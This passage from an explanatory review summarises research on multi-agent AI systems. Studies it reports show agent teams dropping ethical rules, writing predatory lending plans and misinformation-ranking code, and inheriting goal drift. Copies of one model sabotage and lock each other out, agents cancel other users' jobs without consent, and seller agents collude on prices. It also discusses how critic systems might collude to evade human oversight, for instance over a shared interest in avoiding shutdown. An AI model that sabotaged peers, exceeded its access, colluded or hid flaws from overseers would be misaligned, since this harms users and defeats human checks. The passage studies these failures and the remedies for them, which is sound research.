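They also tested two remedies. One compares every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced forbidden actions in every model configuration and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. The other passes a set of permissions down the chain, which each agent can narrow but not widen. It blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. Li and colleagues propose a system that combines similar ideas, with a central record of the rules, a check before every critical action, and limited permissions for each agent. The MasDrift results support the check more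 than the inherited permissions.

### An AI consultancy

The manager's condition was specific to one job, so an agent that had not been told about it could not have followed it. Ethical rules should be less likely to be lost, because developers train them into the model and so every agent on the team has them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents still follow such rules when they work in a team.

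The experiments used 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, and each scenario draws on a case in which a US federal agency acted against a company. One client is a bank that wants 25% more profit from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers often include poorer households and some minority communities. Agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. In the other two tasks, a software team builds a news recommender or a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model also did each task.

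Seven language models from different providers scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well Claude follows its developer's principles. The software tasks needed no judges because the researchers could run each program and count the misinformation it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

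With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals earned nearly full marks. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of the original.

The language models judging the proposals might have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal, and had to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

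### What happened to the objections

In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer products instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed concentrating on zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans that customers would keep refinancing. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the team responded only by adding a plan to document business reasons that the bank could show to regulators. The team's proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

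In other runs, agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them, so the communications director heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the request. An agent in a debate may give up its objection under pressure, but the objecting agents here could keep theirs and still have no effect, because they had no veto and no vote on the final proposal.

Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, often didn't consider ethics at all. Agents with broader roles were more likely to raise concerns, and agents working alone always discussed the ethics of the request. The model had the same training in each case, so the scope of the job seems to have affected whether it applied that training.

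The software teams lost goals in a different way. In one run of the news task, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the single agent in the matching run. In another run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

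In the first of these cases, the agent may simply have misunderstood what the list was for. The code gives "priority" to articles that are probably false, which would make sense in a queue for fact-checkers, and neither agent could see the other's work. Shen and colleagues accept that some alignment failures are really capability failures. Readers would get the same bad articles whatever the cause, but more capable agents might avoid a misunderstanding without any change in their values.

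### Did a better model close the gap?

Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The scores varied little with the structure but a lot with the model. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, with each score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
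|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, mainly because the teams changed while the single agents stayed much the same. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap remained.

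Most tests of OpenAI's models showed no gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, so its teams had little room to score lower. Teams running on GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, and also did worse than single agents on business. The researchers built a rubric from OpenAI's published rules, and under it single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, including the bank task.

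### One manager and eight coders

The Opus 4.5 results suggested that better training might soon solve the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models and found no trend toward improvement. All four researchers had also worked on the earlier study and reused its data, so the new study extends the first and is not an independent replication.

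Their standard team has one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divides the project into eight subtasks and gives one to each coder. The coders share a workspace but can't message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

In the sepsis task, the finished program decides which of 100 patients to treat, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The instructions require the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents must therefore decide how much safety to give up for savings.

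The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the standard team scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The team scored 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The difference was only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1. In a test with 28 sepsis patients, a difference of 59 points means that the team's program sent home 16 or 17 more of them than the single agent's program did.

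But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in the news task, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. In the consultancy tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1, present in some tests of Opus 4.7, and smaller for the rest. So a company that sees a model's teams behave well on one task can't assume they will behave well on another.

### Nobody checks the whole system

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task and say whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, and whether any agent saw that the program was missing sepsis cases. If one did, Claude also had to say whether an agent tried to fix the problem, left it to someone else, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Claude had to support each "yes" with a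 quotation from the transcript.

The standard teams running on Mythos Preview tested the program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to act on it when they did notice. Across the five models, someone in the standard team noticed harm in an average of only 27% of runs. These teams more often failed to notice harm than noticed it and waited for someone else to act, as people do in the classic bystander effect. They missed it because each coder had a module to finish and nobody had the job of checking what the modules did together.

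The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than the standard teams across all five models. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the behaviours matter, but it may overstate their role. The researchers assigned team designs at random, but they couldn't randomly assign which teams would notice a problem. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's final score, which may have influenced its answers even though it had to provide quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance.

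Theorists use "diffusion of responsibility" differently, to mean that more than one party is responsible for the same outcome. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), two factories pollute a river and kill the fish, which would have survived if either factory had held back, so both are responsible. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that some cases like this are unavoidable when parties decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully to the outcome. The theorem concerns blame and does not imply that agents will take less care in a team.

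*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studies behaviour and finds that agents also reason less well in some groups. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the agents recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of accuracy was larger when all the agents came from one model family, so the standard team of nine agents with the same model may be an especially unfavourable case.

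### Why review failed and a safety lead worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. In some teams, each coder needed a reviewer's approval before finishing a subtask. The reviewer could be a specialist, another coder or the manager, and in half of these designs the reviewer was told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the review designs reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety or telling coders to report any concern to the manager.

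A group chat helped some models, as did a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The most effective single change in the sepsis task was to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points each option added to the standard team's safety score in that task.

| Model | Single agent instead of a team | Group chat | Specification | Safety lead | Lead and specification |
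|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |

Only the combination of a lead and a specification reliably brought the teams back into the range of single-agent results. This combination was also the most reliable option in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a specification raised their scores further.

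The two measures seem to work in different ways. Teams with a safety lead tested the program and fixed problems more often, which explained about three quarters of the lead's effect in the sepsis task. The specification didn't lead to more testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious about its own module.

The safety lead probably succeeded because testing the whole program was part of its job, not just because safety was mentioned more often. The message to all eight coders mentioned safety too, but a coder who hears that everyone is responsible still has a module to finish and can assume that someone else will test the whole program. But the lead would be a single point of failure if it misunderstood the safety goal, and the other agents might share its mistake because they all run on the same model.

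### Is a single agent the right yardstick?

Both studies evaluate teams by how far their behavior departs from a single agent's. This is a reasonable test of value stability because developers mostly train and test models as single agents. A hospital that approved a model after testing it alone would want to know if it traded off lives against money differently in a team.

The single agent's choice is less clearly the right one. The instructions in the sepsis task contain two incompatible goals and don't rank them. A program that treats everyone gets a perfect safety score but costs $4,000 per patient, four times the budget. A hospital with limited beds might reasonably want a compromise. The comparison of remedies has the same problem. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead and a specification caught 25 percentage points more cases than a single agent, but the safety score can't show whether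 the extra cost was reasonable.

The single agent may also score well for reasons unrelated to values. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 45 of 50 single agents with Opus 4.5 built the sepsis program around a simple prompt with no worked examples, which treated every patient by default. The teams more often included examples in the prompt, so their programs could distinguish between patients, saving money but missing some cases. A single agent that tried harder to meet the budget might have made the same trade-off. The difference could come partly from how much engineering each side did rather than how much each cared about patients.

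To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues asked the single agent in the consultancy tasks to simulate a discussion among the members before writing. Srinivasan and colleagues also added a second single agent whose instructions stressed its responsibility for safety, and used the range between the two single agents as their target. But the two extra sentences they gave the single agent still provide far less guidance than a lead gets from a specification.

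A better test would measure how far the team and the single agent each depart from a trade-off that the client stated in advance, such as how much to spend to catch one more case. Until someone runs one, the evidence that teams change a model's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they make it worse. The bank proposal is a clearer case, because few people would defend the team's plan by any standard.

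### Drift in a borrowed history

Agents can also gradually lose a goal when they work one after another, each continuing from what the last one did. Arike and colleagues studied this in a simulated investment fund. An agent had a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, and received news and emails that pushed it towards profit. The researchers compared its purchases with those the same model made without pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, when an agent failed to sell shares that no longer fitted its goal.

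In the hardest tests, the agent first had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its main goal, then switch back. All four models drifted more when they had pursued profit for longer, and they drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell.

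Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the detour with a single message of the same length containing one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

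If agents copy the actions in their history, they may also copy actions taken by another agent. Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet take over after a detour by GPT-4o mini, and Claude bought some of the wrong shares for the first time. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

Menon and colleagues used the same simulated fund and found that newer models that resisted drift on their own could still inherit it from another model. Each model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from maximising profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered fully. In a harder test with a 32-step detour,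 only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

Many of the models that failed the harder test invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. They remembered the goal but failed to undo earlier work that conflicted with it. Similarly, a coding agent might write secure code in its own files but leave a colleague's insecure code alone, even though it would state its goal correctly if a tester asked.

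An agent's own history can cause the same problem. When the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps without announcing it, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A model's performance on a test of putting its developer's instructions above a user's did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but often drifted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on it but handled the change of goal well.

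The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The agents had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths put pressure on them to drift towards treating the sickest. Few people would say that the models that resisted this pressure behaved better, even though they were more stable.

The main takeover test also gave every model the history of a single GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have produced different results. Members of an agent team often receive a summary or a finished file instead of a colleague's full history. That would give them fewer actions to copy, but a summary can leave out the original goal.

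### Steering a team back

Both the safety lead and the check against the user's original request give someone a view of the whole job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tests a more active approach, in which a separate agent watches the work and intervenes when it goes off course. At each point, this steering agent quickly decides whether to step in and, if so, reasons at greater length about what to do. In a team, it sees the overall goal and the messages between members, and can add advice to a message or send it back for another try.

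The researchers trained the steering agent by returning to the same point in a run several times and comparing the results of different interventions with those of leaving the team alone. The agent learned to intervene where it made the most difference and to choose interventions that improved the outcome. Its training did not change the agents doing the work.

They tested it on a team of five agents that had different roles and searched for answers to factual questions. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely the team's answer matches the correct one.

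| Steering | Average score | Turns taken by the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

Without training, the steering agent made the team slower and less accurate. After training, it raised the average score by 3.9 or 5.3 points, depending on how often it intervened. The gains came mostly from questions that required several pieces of evidence. The trained agent lowered the score on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

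These results measure correct answers, so they don't show whether steering would protect an ethical rule or a user's condition. The training needs many tasks with answers that a computer can check, and such tasks are hard to find in ethics. If a company rewarded a steering agent only for finished jobs, the agent might also decide that a colleague waiting for the manager's approval was off course and tell it to carry on. To prevent this, the company would have to count the server move as a failure whenever the team deleted the old records without permission, even if every record arrived safely.

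## Open conflict and collusion between agents

The coders and consultants in the previous section worked for one client, even when they lost sight of what the client wanted. Agents whose orders conflict may instead work against each other. Agents may also collude, as when a reviewer who should catch a coder's mistakes agrees to overlook them.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three types, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate:

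- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two agents both want to move the customer records, but each waits for the other to start.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. One agent moves the records to a new server, and another, with orders to keep them where they are, moves them back.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete or check one another. A reviewer approves a coder's untested script because the coder approves the reviewer's.

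Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can come into conflict even when each is faithful to its own user, because the users may want different things. A very loyal agent may even fight harder for what its user wants.

### Three copies with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on conflict, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Anthropic started three copies of one model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. None of the agents knew about the others at first, and at most one could succeed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

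With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, tried to shut one another out and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the fight ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up and refused to take part.
- Truce: all three agreed to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way.
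- No settlement: the fight was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The truce rate doesn't measure how much harm the agents did before the fights ended. The Mythos models often locked the others out before looking for a peaceful solution, and in some episodes an agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster. The agents could undo most of the damage on a test machine, but if they had fought over a company's only copy of its records, a truce after two hours might have come too late to prevent permanent loss.

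### Which values gave way

The three copies had the same training, so they presumably had the same standards of honesty and respect for other people's work. Each also had an order from its user. During the fight, the agents abandoned these standards to follow their orders, though they were still aware of them. In one episode, an agent running on Mythos Preview reasoned that locking the others out could harm real colleagues, then weighed this against the risk of a fight that would make the system unusable.

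When agents made a truce, they followed their standards again instead of the user's order. Many removed their hostile programs, left written apologies, explained the contradiction in their orders and asked for a human to step in. An agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

Measured by how long they kept pursuing their assigned goals, the most aggressive agents had the most stable values, since they were still at it after four hours. But at most one of the three orders could succeed, so at least two agents had to give theirs up. A company would want an agent to consistently rank leaving a colleague's work intact above finishing the job. The models that made peace eventually acted on this ranking, but they didn't start with it.

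Part of the conflict came from the agents' mistaken belief that their colleagues were saboteurs, which gave them a reason to defend themselves. That reason disappears once an agent learns that its colleague has a different order. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and Anthropic thinks this caused them to escalate. Correcting the belief ended the hostility, but the agents' orders still contradicted each other, so they needed a way to choose a language.

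In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to choose the version of the program that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers handed over the program without resisting. They kept an agreement that nobody could enforce, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to settle disputes by contract. But the users had not agreed to a contest, and two of them would have discovered that their agents had abandoned their instructions under rules the winner helped to choose. The agents that asked for a human left that decision to people.

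### When every user has an agent

Users' requests more often compete for something scarce, with room for compromise, than aim to overwrite one another's work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of handling such competing requests: a single agent serving all the users, and a separate agent for each user, with the agents able to message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models in each of four settings. The table gives the results for two of the models in three of the settings.

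| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For the budget and the queue, the figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and whose displaced patient got a new appointment. In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

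Open fighting explains little of this. In the budget setting, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, some agents placed the order before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of completed episodes, but had it in view in only 47% to 67%. Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, these failures count as conflict because the users had different goals, but an unread message looks more like miscoordination. A designer who sorted failures only by the agents' goals could therefore choose the wrong remedy.

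Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent an average of between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. The average was 0.59 for Sonnet 5, and Opus 5's agents never did it. Episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because stopping or shrinking jobs freed the budget for more valuable ones. A company that looked only at the group's output could therefore choose a model that cancels its users' work without asking.

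Agents also overrode the special request at least once in 65% to 77% of the group orders, depending on the model. In more than half of the orders handled by Claude teams, an agent made a claim about a person without evidence. The researchers used Opus 5 to identify these claims, including those made by agents running on Opus 5, and had not checked its judgements against human judgements. They also could not show that the overrides or the invented claims caused the worse results.

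Whether communication helped depended on the setting. In the budget setting, teams that could not exchange messages achieved almost nothing (7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5). But in the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). They could still read shared notes about each patient, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

### What helped the users' agents

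No single remedy worked in all four settings:

- Computing budget: the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent.
- Code queue: teams reached 97% when every agent knew the order of priority and a lead dropped the least important change at the start. Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead, as long as they knew the order.
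- Clinic: the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.
- Group orders: the system refused to place an order until the agent had read all its messages. When the researchers reran failed episodes with this block, 73% of Opus 5's teams and 62% of Sonnet 5's honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without it. Letting only a lead place the order made no difference.

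The improved clinic teams beat the single agent, but the single agent didn't have the new instructions and might have improved too. Missing information often wasn't the cause of the clinic teams' failures. When Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. Opus 5's agents tended to book a later day rather than move a routine appointment. The new instructions told them whose claim took priority.

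The priority order did the same for the code queue. An agent that has heard only from its own user can't easily judge whether another user's work matters more, and it has little reason to put its user last. Someone has to rank the users' claims, and a designer can do so before the agents start. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often have nobody in a position to rank them.

### Why different systems might fail to collude

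Too much agreement between agents is dangerous when people rely on them to check one another. Drexler thinks designers can prevent it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers question-answering systems that are far more capable than people and might deceive them. Drexler suggests having some systems propose plans and others look for faults, while people make the choice. A common objection is that such systems would all collude against their users. He answers that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers can choose the conditions. He restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* and adds that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

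| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some have opposed goals |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
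| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack that shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are also good engineering. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and a critic is more useful if its job is to find faults. A model that starts each task without memory of the last one gives more predictable results and can't reciprocate help it received earlier.

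Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty critics, it is about 1%. But copies given the same task often act alike, and if the ten critics are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that all stay silent is 80%, the same as with one critic.

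Copies may also have a reason to cooperate, even if they meet only once. An agent that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does should expect them both to make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Short tasks would therefore not prevent collusion between agents that think this way. But copies don't always cooperate. Those in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma all betrayed one another at once.

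### When breaking ranks pays

Agents that don't reason alike can still sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers. If all four charge about 2.05, the best price for the group, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep theirs, it earns 0.34. If all four compete, each earns 0.08.

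Suppose the sellers keep the high price until someone undercuts it, and compete in every round after that. Let d be the probability that there will be another round. A seller's expected earnings are then

if it holds the price: 0.20 / (1 − d)

if it undercuts: 0.34 + 0.08d / (1 − d)

Undercutting brings an extra 0.14 now and costs 0.12 in every later round. It pays if d is below 0.14/0.26, or about 54%, meaning the seller expects fewer than about 1.2 further rounds. Undercutting always pays if this is certain to be the last round.

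A designer could also reward the seller for exposing the others. The table adds such a reward to the 0.34.

| Reward for breaking ranks | Breaking ranks pays if the chance of another round is below | Expected further rounds at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 2.8 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 9.5 |

A larger reward makes collusion harder to sustain, but no fixed reward rules it out if the agents expect to deal with one another for long enough. This supports Drexler's emphasis on short tasks. The calculation also assumes that the others notice the price cut. If they don't, they can't punish it, and cutting the price is profitable however long the relationship lasts. Repeated dealings make collusion possible but not certain, because sellers who all expect competition have no reason to raise their prices alone.

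### Matching prices without a message

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, charged them all the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

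Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because competition can also push sellers with the same costs to the same price. The price level matters too. Anthropic judged that the agents were still colluding, which fits the calculation, because the sellers met repeatedly and could see any price cut. Removing the private channel changed one of Drexler's conditions, but several others still favoured collusion, including the agents' similar goals and their ability to watch each other.

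Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed more of the conditions, one at a time. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Most were "patient", meaning they had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while short-sighted sellers prioritised immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
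| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| Two patient, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

Most of these results support Drexler. Collusion was weaker when the sellers had different time horizons or unequal information, and pairing a language model with a simpler learning program kept prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Collusion nearly vanished with five sellers. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, but they took longer to settle. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model took the lead and the smaller one followed. So diversity can help agents collude if it gives them clear roles.

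The agents in Anthropic's game colluded in groups of up to eight, so five is not a general limit. Those agents ran on different models and could all read the same price list, either of which might explain the difference.

### Sellers from four companies

If diversity prevents collusion, sellers running on models from different companies should compete harder. Lee tested this with inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers who couldn't communicate, either all on one model, split evenly between two models, or each on a different model. Lee ran every possible market of these three types 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

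When all four sellers ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none of it, but their disagreement didn't help buyers, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling.

Mixed markets were no less collusive overall than markets with a single model. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others followed. The Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini and took more of the profit. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only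 about a fifth of new price cuts by lowering its own price. The agents therefore didn't need the harsh punishment in the calculation to keep prices high. More capable models that reason at length might behave differently.

Buying models from several companies is therefore a poor substitute for giving them different goals. Lee's sellers were all instructed to maximise long-run profit, and they could all benefit from high prices.

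### Opposed goals and shared interests

Drexler's critics would be in a different position. Suppose a critic gains a point for every real flaw it finds in a plan, and the proposer loses a point. Their scores always add up to zero, so no deal can leave both better off, however many times they meet.

This works only if the two systems care about nothing but the points. If both also want to avoid being shut down, and revealing a flaw would get them both shut down, both gain if the critic stays silent. Sceptics of Drexler's argument expect highly capable systems to find such common interests, including some that their designers overlooked. To rule this out, a designer would have to know the systems' real goals, and a designer who could learn them might not need the critics. Training also gives most language models much of the same knowledge, which makes it harder to keep them from understanding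 their shared situation.

Drexler answers that the systems need not oppose each other in everything, because a single critic speaking up can end the deception. But people have to believe the critic. In Anthropic's tests of group decisions, a lone agent with decisive evidence usually failed to change the outcome. A designer who relies on one honest critic therefore needs a way to check its claim.

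Rewarding a critic for every accusation would also give it a reason to invent flaws, like the reviewer that objects to every server move. People would soon learn to ignore it, and a proposer could then get a dangerous plan past them. Rewarding only flaws that someone confirms avoids this, but it works best where flaws are easy to confirm, as with a failed backup, and worst on questions of value, where the critic and the judge may disagree.

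Keeping agents apart also has drawbacks. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's findings were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods turned up similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of work. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger group had missed.
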